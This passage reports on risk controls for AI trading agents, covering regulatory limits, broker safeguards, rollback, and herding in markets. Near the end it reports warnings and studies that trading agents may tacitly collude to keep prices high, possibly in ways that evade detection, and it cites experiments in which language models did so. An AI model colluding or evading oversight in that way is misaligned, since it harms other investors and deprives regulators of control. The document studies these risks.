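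Firms also get their limits wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of findings by the brokers' self-regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, excluded some order types from price checks, or failed to ensure that temporary increases were reversed. Others relied on several separate checks without looking at a customer's overall activity. Private owners can make similar mistakes, such as raising an agent's cap for one large trade and forgetting to lower it. FINRA also distinguishes a hard block, which keeps an order from reaching the market, from a soft block, which holds it until an employee reviews and releases it.

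The SEC's 11 June 2026 proposal to abolish Rule 611 would change the wording of Rule 15c3-5 but probably not its capital thresholds. Rule 611 generally prevents trades at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the provisions that would need matching amendments, but the 2011 text of Rule 15c3-5 mentions Rule 611 only in an exemption for brokers that route orders on behalf of exchanges. Comments on the proposal were due by 17 August, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026).

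In the European Union, the main requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires limits on the value and size of each order and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must also use price collars, which automatically block or cancel orders at prices outside a set range. The order and message limits target unusually large orders and floods of messages, so an agent that places six €50 orders an hour would stay far below them.

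RTS 6 also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The function does not close positions the firm already holds. If a faulty agent has bought €5,000 of shares and has one more order waiting, the kill function cancels the order, but the owner still holds the shares. The regulation therefore calls for separate arrangements for managing outstanding positions. *Resilience of Trading Systems* adds that a firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and must test its arrangements every year.

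RTS 6 doesn't mention AI. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, touched on the use of AI in a 26 February briefing for national supervisors, which also covered limits applied to orders before they reach the market. The briefing is not binding, but according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, firms should use their annual self-assessments to consider how AI affects their trading algorithms.

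ESMA treats trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any single parameter of the order, even if people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. A firm therefore probably could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve each of an agent's orders. But RTS 6 places these duties on investment firms, so it does not require a private investor who runs an agent to set a cap or build a kill function.

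### What brokers offer customers who connect an agent

Private owners depend on the limits their broker offers and on any they build themselves. Finder compared the published disclosures of five American platforms. All five leave the risk of the agent's decisions with the customer:

| Platform | Safeguards | Who is responsible for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account, a notification for each trade, and the option to disconnect at any time | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades |
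| Public | The customer approves each agent before it starts, and all actions stay within Public's own system | The customer must judge whether a strategy is suitable and check the instructions |
| SoFi (through Composer) | The customer sets trading rules in advance and can test them on past prices | The customer makes the final decision on every trade |
| Coinbase | A separate sub-account with user-set limits on capital, assets and trade size | The customer takes full responsibility for the trading |
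| Webull | The agent connects to the main account, with no separate sub-account described | The customer must verify orders and watch positions, and Webull accepts no liability |

Composer follows rules that the customer has fixed in advance, so it is closer to a conventional trading program than to an agent that reads the news and decides what to buy. Coinbase Advisor, a separate Coinbase product, asks for the customer's approval before it takes any action. Coinbase has registered it as an investment adviser with a duty to act in the client's interest, but the customer is still responsible for the trades.

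Coinbase describes the most useful limits of the five, because it combines a separate pot of money with a cap on each trade. Public's approval happens before the agent starts, so it can catch a badly written strategy but not a balance that the agent later misreads. With Webull, a faulty agent could reach everything in the customer's main account. A Webull customer who wants a firm limit would need to keep other savings elsewhere or put a cap in the code that connects the agent.

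Robinhood's main safeguard is that the agent can use only the money its owner has moved into the agent account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). That deposit was a clear upper bound on trading losses when agents could only buy shares and sell ones the customer owned, as in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. According to Finder, Robinhood has since added options and crypto, and was still introducing trade approvals. Robinhood's general disclosures warn that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so whether the deposit is still a firm limit depends on which strategies Robinhood allows agents to use.

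The separate account also doesn't limit what the agent can see. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that a connected agent can trade in only one of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can read the account numbers, holdings and order history of all of them. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* explains that the AI provider's terms govern the data once the provider receives them. It also says that Robinhood doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect. Robinhood's overview adds that AI-driven strategies may be difficult to stop in real time.

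Purchases need their own limit. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents alongside the trading accounts. A credit card draws on a line of credit, so the money in the trading account doesn't cap what an agent can spend on the card.

Investor insurance doesn't fill these gaps. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including $250,000 in cash, if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value. If an agent buys $5,000 of a stock by mistake and its price halves, the customer bears the $2,500 loss even though the broker is a member of the corporation.

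The brokers' terms may not settle who pays. Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress wrote to the SEC on 23 June to ask whether using an outside agent changes a broker's legal duties to its customer. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order size for agent accounts, and requested answers by 31 July. When Finder published its comparison, it had found no public reply.

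## What can be undone after an agent has acted?

If an agent buys 100 shares by mistake, undoing the purchase completely would mean restoring the agent's memory and code, the account's ledger of money and holdings, and the outside world, including market prices and what other people have decided since. Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, normally works only on the agent itself. The owner can load an old backup in minutes, but the 100 shares stay in the account. The owner can sell them at the current market price, but can't undo any effect the original order had on the market.

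### Restarting an agent with an old memory

Suppose on Monday evening an agent has $5,000 in cash and no shares, and its owner saves a backup of the agent. On Tuesday it buys 100 shares at $50. On Wednesday it starts making odd decisions, so the owner restores Monday's backup. The agent's notes now list $5,000 and no shares, while the account holds 100 shares and no cash. If the account can't borrow, the broker will reject the agent's next purchase. If it can, the agent may buy another 100 shares with borrowed money. An order the agent left open at the exchange on Tuesday can also still go through, and the restored agent has no record of it.

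Restoring a backup can therefore create a state error even if the backup is perfect. To prevent this, the code has to reconcile the agent's records, including its open orders, with the broker's before the restored agent makes its first decision.

Lobstar Wilde, the crypto bot that gave away its entire token holding in February 2026, shows that a correct balance may still not be enough. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, its builder, Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), traces the accident to a crash several hours earlier. A tool name longer than 200 characters had got into the bot's conversation history, and the model provider rejected every request that contained it.

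OpenClaw, the software running the bot, normally prompts the agent to save anything important to disk, then summarises the conversation before it reaches the model's length limit. Neither step worked here, because both needed a successful call to the model. Pash had to start a new session. The files describing the bot's identity and tools survived, but the bot's only information about what was in its wallet was in the lost conversation.

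A stranger had created a token in the bot's name and given the bot 5% of the supply. When Pash told the bot to catch up by reading its old conversations, it rediscovered a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged for money. Someone then asked for 4 SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320. The bot bought roughly $300 worth of the token, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all. Nearly all of them had come from the stranger.

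The bot read an accurate balance but lacked the balance from before the purchase, which it could have subtracted to find out how many tokens it had bought. Ordinary code could do this for every purchase without relying on the agent's memory.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. Pash's version is more convincing, because if the bot had misplaced three zeros, the wrong number would have matched the wallet's full contents only by coincidence. However, Pash's version is still one person's account of his own software.

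The gift's value is also uncertain. Pash puts it at roughly $450,000 in one passage and $400,000 in another, while Finance Magnates puts it at about $250,000. These are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000, or 9% to 16% of the paper value, because there were too few buyers. The tokens had also cost Pash almost nothing. He reports that the bot's wallet, which started with $50,000, held more than $300,000 by the end of the day because publicity about the mistake increased trading and the bot earned a fee on each trade.

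Finance Magnates found no indication that anyone had reversed the transfer. Restoring the bot's lost conversation after the transfer would have given the bot a record of where the tokens came from, but the tokens would still have been in someone else's wallet.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Databases have a similar problem with long tasks. A database transaction normally either succeeds or changes nothing, but to guarantee this the database may have to lock the data until the task is finished, which can keep other users waiting for hours. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a task into a series of smaller transactions, which they called a saga. Each step becomes permanent as soon as it succeeds, and each has a compensating action that offsets it if a later step fails.

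If a saga completes steps T₁, T₂ and T₃ but fails at T₄, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

For example, an agent might sell $1,000 of one stock to buy another. If the purchase fails, the compensating action is to buy the first stock back. If that stock's price has risen by 1%, the $1,000 buys about 1% fewer shares than the agent sold. A compensating action corrects the effect of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state, and in a market it almost never restores that state exactly.

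### Reversing a purchase after a 3% fall

Suppose an agent buys $1,000 of a coin by mistake, and the price falls 3% before anyone notices. Selling the coins brings in $970. The exchange also charges a fee on both trades. If P is the amount the agent spent on the coin, d the fall in its price and f the fee as a share of each trade, the total loss is:

loss = P × [d + f × (2 − d)]

The fee matters a great deal:

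| Fee on each trade | Loss from the price | Fees | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $30 | $0.99 | $30.99 |
| 0.5% | $30 | $9.85 | $39.85 |
| 2.3%, as in DX Terminal Pro | $30 | $45.31 | $75.31 |

These figures leave out slippage, so the real loss on a thinly traded token would be higher.

The owner has already lost the $30 by the time they discover the mistake, and selling the coin doesn't add to that loss. Waiting for the price to recover is a new bet, which the owner should make only if the coin would have been worth buying anyway. If the price had risen by 3%, selling would have made money at the two lower fees, but an owner who didn't want the exposure would have needed to sell just as much.

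The time available to act depends on the market. Judging by the hourly moves in DXAP's data, the typical move would reach 3% after almost four days in the calmest sixth of positions, but after only about three hours in the most volatile sixth.

A compensating action can also go wrong. If the exchange completes the sale but the confirmation gets lost, software that tries again may sell the coins twice and leave the account owing coins it doesn't have. The code can prevent this by attaching the same unique identifier to every attempt, provided the exchange rejects orders with an identifier it has already received.

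### Undo in agent software

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed GoEX, software that carries out a language model's actions and lets the user reverse them. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a plan beforehand. Waiting to judge the result is safe only if the user can undo the action or knows that the possible harm is small.

That argument is weaker for trading than for sending messages or editing files. A user can see at once that a message went to the wrong person, but a profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether a trade was a mistake. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better. They also point out that feedback on a model's actions can arrive after later steps have built on a mistake.

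One of GoEx's two ways to undo an action is reversal, in which it carries out the action immediately and runs an opposite one if the user objects. GoEx keeps a table of actions and their opposites. If an action isn't in the table, a language model suggests an opposite, and GoEx records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. Developers who need firmer guarantees can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions in it.

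An action meant to undo another has to match the details of what happened. Patil and colleagues note that "delete a message" doesn't reverse "send a message" unless it specifies how many messages to delete. Similarly, if an agent orders 100 shares and the exchange fills only 60, selling 100 to undo the order would leave the account owing 40 shares.

The other method, versioning, holds a database change open until the user approves it, or saves earlier versions of files. This makes undoing changes more reliable but slows the system down. GoEx can also test a reversal on a simplified copy of a database first. A trader on a stock exchange has neither option, because the exchange won't hold a completed trade open while the buyer decides whether to keep it, and a copy of the market wouldn't include the people on the other side of the trade.

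For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but give the agent no access to a bank account. GoEx does this rather crudely, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request and supplying only the credentials for that service. An agent told to trade on one exchange would have no password for another, but it could still lose all the money held on the first. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the reversals succeed.

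*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents that plan and carry out tasks. It saves each step's inputs, outputs, reasoning and context, so the system can compensate for a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. If a failure affects the whole task, the system uses a record of the dependencies between steps to order the compensating actions.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, because the repair can introduce a new error. Retrying failed steps also makes the context more complex, which raises the chance of further mistakes. There is little reason to take this risk for an ordinary trade, because code can record how many shares the exchange delivered and sell that number.

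The order of actions can matter as much as their content. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system that waits for each external tool call to finish before starting the next. If the task fails, the system compensates for every completed call in reverse order. Waiting prevents calls from finishing out of sequence, but the price can change in the meantime.

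Rollback is also harder when several agents share one account. Suppose one agent buys ten shares by mistake, and another sells six of them before anyone notices. If the first agent's rollback then sells ten, the account ends up owing six shares. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists coordinating rollback across agents as an open problem. It also says that rollback is where current production systems fall furthest short of its design. The design's requirements include an opposite operation that restores the external system to its earlier state, which a trade on an open market can't guarantee.

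### Cancelling a trade on an exchange or a blockchain

A trader can sometimes get an exchange to cancel a trade instead of having to offset it. American stock exchanges can cancel trades as "clearly erroneous", usually after a member firm requests a review, which it must normally do within 30 minutes of the trade. A private investor has to ask through a broker. The rules depend mainly on how far the price was from the market, so they give little help to someone who bought the wrong company at a fair price. After Knight Capital's accident in 2012, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. Such a rule would not cover the agent that keeps buying $50 of a coin at the market price.

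The deadline is short partly because cancellation also affects the other side of the trade. A person who bought shares from a faulty agent at a bargain price may already have sold them, and would owe shares if the exchange cancelled only the original trade.

A trade in American shares is binding as soon as the exchange executes it. Since May 2024, most of these trades have settled one business day later, when the shares and money officially change hands, but the buyer can't withdraw just because the trade hasn't settled. The buyer can sell the same shares before the market closes, which offsets the purchase but doesn't recover any loss.

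A blockchain transfer becomes final within seconds on some networks and in about 15 minutes on others. After that, usually no operator can cancel it. The issuers of some tokens tied to the dollar can freeze them, and a crypto exchange can freeze a customer's account, but a memecoin typically has no authority that can freeze it. The sender can ask the recipient, who in Lobstar Wilde's case had begged for the money, to return it.

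### Waiting before an order takes effect

When an action can't be undone, delaying it can give someone time to cancel it. Many email programs with an "undo send" button hold the message for a few seconds before sending it. An agent's software could hold every transfer above $1,000 for an hour and notify the owner. That might have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, since Pash was awake and had been talking to the bot that day.

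Patil and colleagues suggest a related feature called a dry run, in which a service shows what an action would do before carrying it out. A preview reading "This will send 52 million tokens, the entire balance" would have been hard to misunderstand. But a delay or preview helps only if a person or program uses it to check the action, and an agent with the same false belief would probably approve its own transfer.

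Delay costs little if the agent has no special insight into prices, because the price is about as likely to fall as to rise during the wait. An agent that trades on news could lose most of its advantage. Delaying an order that reduces risk could cost much more, because at 5 times leverage, an hourly price move of 1.75% changes the account by almost 9%. It makes more sense to delay outgoing transfers and new purchases but let sales that reduce exposure go through immediately.

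The lending platform Moonwell used a much longer delay, and could not shorten it when something went wrong.

### A price of $1.12 and a five-day wait

Moonwell's programs run on several blockchains. Users deposit a crypto asset as collateral and borrow others against it. If the collateral's value falls too low, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. Moonwell gets its prices from an oracle, a program that supplies outside data to a blockchain.

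On 15 February 2026, a change approved by Moonwell's token holders introduced an error in the price of cbETH, a token that represents ether and the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and Moonwell's price oracle should have multiplied that ratio by the dollar price of ether. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle skipped this step and reported cbETH at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200.

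Suppose a user had deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,500. With cbETH priced at $1.12, the loan appeared to have almost no collateral. A trading bot could repay about a dollar of the debt and take the cbETH, which was worth $2,200. The borrower would still owe about $1,499 but would have little reason to repay it, so Moonwell would probably be left with that much bad debt. The borrower would keep the $1,500 but still be about $700 worse off.

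Bots took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell's bad debt reached about $1.78 million. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous and strongly critical account, the bots started in the same block as the change. Four minutes later, the risk manager Anthias Labs noticed the wrong price and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost zero.

Lowering the limit stopped further borrowing, but some users had already deposited a little collateral and borrowed cbETH cheaply at the false price. Rekt attributes the bad debt in cbETH to these users and puts it at $1.03 million, or 58% of the total. Existing borrowers also remained exposed to the bots. According to the post-mortem, correcting the oracle required a five-day vote and waiting period that nobody could bypass.

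It isn't clear how much this wait cost borrowers, because neither Protos nor Rekt breaks down the losses by time. Protos reports that bots continued to seize collateral after the limits changed. Rekt does too, but elsewhere claims that the bots had already taken all 1,096 cbETH before Anthias Labs reacted. If so, an immediate correction after four minutes would have saved borrowers very little.

A waiting period gives users time to inspect a change or withdraw their money before a harmful one takes effect. Here, the review before the change missed the error, 99.1% of votes were in favour, and the waiting period then delayed the repair. Moonwell could have had a separate emergency rule that let a risk manager pause seizures of collateral without changing any prices. Such a pause is also risky, because the platform needs to sell collateral quickly when prices really are falling. An automatic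 check that rejected a sudden 99.9% drop in price would have been faster than a pause or the repair, but it could occasionally block a genuine crash.

Correcting the oracle could not recover the seized tokens, because the bots had followed the platform's rules. Moonwell instead proposed to compensate borrowers. MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers had lost a net $2.68 million. The plan would first distribute about $310,000, less than 12% of the total, and repay the rest from future revenue. It needed two further votes by token holders.

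Quick limits didn't prevent a larger loss later that year. In August, an attacker manipulated the price of another token and took almost $9 million from Moonwell (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). A security firm flagged the attack about an hour after it began, and Moonwell later cut its borrowing limits to almost nothing.

### Whether AI caused Moonwell's error

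Press coverage in February focused on a note in Moonwell's code history that named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to faulty code that Claude had co-authored. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated.

Claude may have written the faulty price setting, but the co-author note shows only that it helped with the code. Rekt concludes that the AI made the error, but its list of Claude's contributions includes only other changes, such as a test for negative prices and the removal of an unused import.

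Human reviewers and GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, also missed the mistake. The developer Mikko Ohtamaa pointed out that the tests didn't check whether the resulting price was reasonable, and that such a check would catch the error whether a person or an AI had made it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

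Moonwell had also lost $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November through other pricing failures, before Claude Opus 4.6 was available, which suggests that weak price checks were a longer-standing problem. In February, conventional bots rather than language-model agents seized the collateral, using a price that Moonwell's own programs accepted.

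## What happens when many agents react to the same data?

The bots that seized collateral at Moonwell all acted on the same false price, but their trades did not change it, because it came from a faulty calculation. On an exchange, trades do move the price, so one agent's sale becomes part of the data that every other agent reads next.

### How a fall in price causes more selling

Suppose a headline reports that a regulator is investigating the company behind a coin. Some agents read it and sell, and the price drops 2%. On the next turn, every agent's prompt shows the drop, even if the agent never saw the headline. Agents that follow price trends sell because the price is falling. Others reach their loss limits, and exchanges liquidate some of the agents that trade with leverage. News sites then write about the fall, and agents may read those articles as further bad news. All this selling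 pushes the price down again.

Every agent in this example can have correct records and a sensible reason to sell, so reconciliation would not catch the problem.

The total fall depends on three amounts. N is what the agents sell because of the headline, D is how much selling it takes to move the price by 1%, and F is how much more the agents sell for each 1% the price falls. The first wave lowers the price by N/D percent. That fall triggers further sales, which lower the price by F/D times as much, and so on:

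total fall in percent = N/D × (1 + F/D + (F/D)² + …) = N/(D − F)

If agents sell $10 million because of the headline and another $3 million for each 1% fall, the result depends heavily on D:

| Selling needed to move the price 1% | First fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| $5 million | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| $3.5 million | 2.9% | 20% |
| $3 million or less | 3.3% or more | No limit in this model |

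Buyers looking for a bargain offset some of the selling. If they buy $2 million for every 1% fall, the net F is $1 million, and the 20% fall in the third row shrinks to 4%. Real markets aren't this regular, but the formula explains why a moderate sale can cause a crash on a day when buyers have withdrawn.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC, the American futures regulator, published a joint report on the crash that September. Its account starts with one large investor, which began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. The investor's program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

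High-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, bought many of these contracts, soon tried to resell them, and ended up passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, which made the large investor's program sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a target of 9% of volume rises from 900 contracts to 1,800, even though nobody new wants to buy.

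Meanwhile, standing orders to buy E-minis shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Individual shares kept falling because many firms had paused their programs to check whether the prices were real. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m., most shares were back near their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those levels. The market-wide circuit breaker of the time did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell about 9%.

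The official account has not settled the cause. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on that day. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed.

### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama had been injured. According to press reports, the S&P 500 fell by about 0.9% within roughly three minutes, a paper loss of around $136 billion, and recovered almost all of it by about 1:13 p.m.

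The drop ended after the Associated Press and the White House said within minutes that the report was false, and traders bought again. The drop was far too small to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. Programs that scan the news probably did some of the early selling, but people read Twitter too, and nobody has established how much each contributed.

An agent that decides every five minutes could easily have sold near the low and bought back after the recovery. That would have cost $45 on a $5,000 account, or $225 at 5 times leverage. Wang and Saxena found that fabricated news changed 62% of a simple agent's decisions, which suggests that many such agents would have sold. The tweet was easy to disprove, but a false rumour about a company's accounts could take days to check.

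### A rush into one coin

On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in DX Terminal Pro bought a coin called FEET within one hour. Barton and colleagues counted 441 purchases in the peak minute. Each agent made a decision about every five minutes, so the fleet made roughly 690 decisions a minute. Almost two-thirds of the agents deciding in that peak minute must therefore have bought FEET.

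The agents differed only in their holdings and their users' settings and instructions. These differences evidently mattered, since more than half of the agents did not buy FEET in that hour.

Barton and colleagues also report that 92.9% of trades fell in five-minute windows with both buyers and sellers, and conclude that agents were trading in both directions. This is weaker evidence of balance than it seems. The fleet averaged about 50 actions per window, so most windows would contain both a purchase and a sale even if nearly all the agents agreed. A window with 440 purchases and one sale would count as two-sided. The amount bought minus the amount sold would be a better measure.

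The fleet's 3,878 "sell cascades" may overstate the herding. A cascade meant at least ten agents selling within ten minutes. Ten agents are 0.3% of the fleet, and the fleet took about 100 actions in an average ten minutes, so many of these cascades may have been ordinary trading.

The agents' portfolios became more alike over the three weeks. Barton and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of coins two agents both held by the number that at least one of them held. The average over all pairs rose from 0.304 to 0.473. The organisers eliminated coins during the event, though, which may explain much of the increase. If two agents each pick six coins at random, the measure averages about 0.35 when there are 12 coins to choose from and about 0.51 when there are nine.

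The successor fleet, DXAP, gives better evidence that a shared screen can steer agents with different strategies. Besides the top three gainers, its software showed agents the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. Agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in assets on these lists, compared with the 8.9% expected from random picks. They favored the listed assets under every strategy type and prompt template, so giving agents different instructions did not stop them from crowding into the same assets.

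### When more model traders make prices more accurate

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when language models make up a growing share of a market. They split each agent's trade into two parts. One corrects the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and the other covers everything else, such as reactions to recent price trends or analysts' opinions.

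If the agents' leftovers are independent, they tend to cancel out. If they are correlated, adding agents helps only up to a point. For N agents whose leftovers each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average leftover is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of almost 0.5. At that correlation, the typical leftover in the average trade would be 31% smaller with 100 agents than with one, compared with 90% smaller if the agents were independent.

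More capable models had more similar residuals. Sharing a developer made no measurable difference, so Ross and colleagues argue that using models from several providers would not remove the main cause of the correlation. The test is too small to give much confidence in this, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models and so weren't independent observations. Weak models may also have looked different from the rest because their answers were more erratic. A similar residual isn't necessarily a shared mistake either, since it can include sensible reactions to a price trend.

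The researchers then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 in round 33 and fell to $90 in round 66. The language models received a noisy estimate of the true value, while random traders had no information about it. As models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. With only models trading, the average gap between the price and the true value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong.

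In these conditions, it helps if agents all do the same thing. If an asset is worth $120 and trades at $100, the price corrects faster when all the agents buy than when some buy and others sell.

Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the estimate is $120 and the price is $100. An agent that believes the comments concludes that the asset is worth only $92 to $96, so it sells when it should buy. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

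The average gap between price and value grew with the models' share of the market. With only models trading, it was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Price swings also grew with the models' share, though less when the comments were neutral. Some of that extra movement may have been useful, because a price that adjusts quickly to a new value has to move sharply.

In this experiment, risk rose when the agents shared false information about the asset's value, believed it, and made up a large part of the market. The simulation's price formula also implies that the same orders would do more damage in a thinly traded asset.

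The test was severe because all the comments agreed, never stopped, and told the agents to trade on the lower estimate. A well-informed investor would buy when the asset became cheap, but the random traders had no reason to. The false tweet in 2013 moved prices for only a few minutes because people with better information soon bought. The simulation is mild in one respect, since it has no liquidations to force agents to sell as prices fall.

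### Runs on a simulated fund

Investors can also rush to sell because they expect others to. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied this using a simulated mutual fund in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026. If many investors withdraw early, the fund has to sell its investments cheaply, which leaves less for those who stay. An investor does best to stay if the fund's investments are strong and to leave if they are weak. In between, the best choice depends on what the other investors do.

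The run-like behaviour came from Q-learning agents, which are not language models. A Q-learning agent keeps a score for each possible action and adjusts it after seeing the result. When the fund had a small chance of default, these agents too often withdrew when staying would have been better for them.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". Suppose leaving always pays $95, while staying pays $110 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time. Staying is worth $99 on average. But an agent that gets nothing on one of its first tries will underestimate the value of staying and rarely choose it again, so it misses the good results that would have corrected its estimate.

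The language models calculated the average payoff and were largely unaffected by the default risk. They had trouble in the middle range, where copies of the same model with the same prompt made different guesses about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed. When each agent instead received a slightly different private signal about the fund's investments, their guesses became more alike and they behaved much as theory predicts.

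So the experiment is evidence that some learning algorithms can start a run without good reason, but not that language models do. Its language-model agents caused a different problem for a fund manager, who could not predict how many of them would withdraw.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, an earlier Federal Reserve study by Hansen and Lee (2025), repeated classic experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information than people had, but they could be induced to follow the crowd when explicitly told to maximise profit. This matters for trading agents because their job is usually to maximise profit.

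These studies use different definitions of herding. Lee (2026) defines it as ignoring private information to follow the market. By that definition, the 1,544 agents that bought FEET may not have been herding, because each may have reached the same decision independently from nearly the same prompt. The effect on the coin's price would be the same either way. The distinction between following others and deciding independently also helps explain why Ross and colleagues found strong similarities between models while Anand and colleagues found disagreement, because the models in the Ross study judged the same facts, while those in the Anand study had to guess what other investors would do.

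### Herding, collusion and liquidity

In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, and that the danger would be greater if their objectives drifted. She now asks whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm can use its own models well.

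She raised three possible remedies to investigate. Markets could be made resilient enough to cope with agents, agents could have public policy goals built into their objectives, and authorities could introduce guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, could give the impression that the Bank was further along.

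The research she referred to is Project Logos, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, an organisation owned by central banks) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Its researchers observe language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). They plan to compare the models with simpler rule-based agents and look for the causes of correlated behaviour (BIS, *Project Logos* poster).

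Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, put more weight on collusion and liquidity. He warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). He had raised similar concerns in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) about semi-autonomous "deep trading agents" that their human traders might not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that he thought such agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that he warned heads of trading they would be held responsible.

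Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Two agents might both earn money by offering to buy a share at $99.90 and sell it at $100.10. If one narrows the gap between its prices to win more business, the other does the same, and both earn less. Over time, each may learn to keep a wider gap, perhaps buying at $99.80 and selling at $100.20, and every other investor then pays twice as much to trade. Anand and colleagues cite experiments in which Q-learning programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and others in which language models did so. Those experiments concerned sellers setting prices for goods, so they are only indirect evidence about exchanges.

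Liquidity is the quantity D in the formula, the amount of selling a market can absorb before its price moves by 1%. If the agents that normally buy all withdraw on the same warning sign, D collapses just when others need to sell, as it did in 2010. The same signal can therefore cause both herding and a loss of liquidity.

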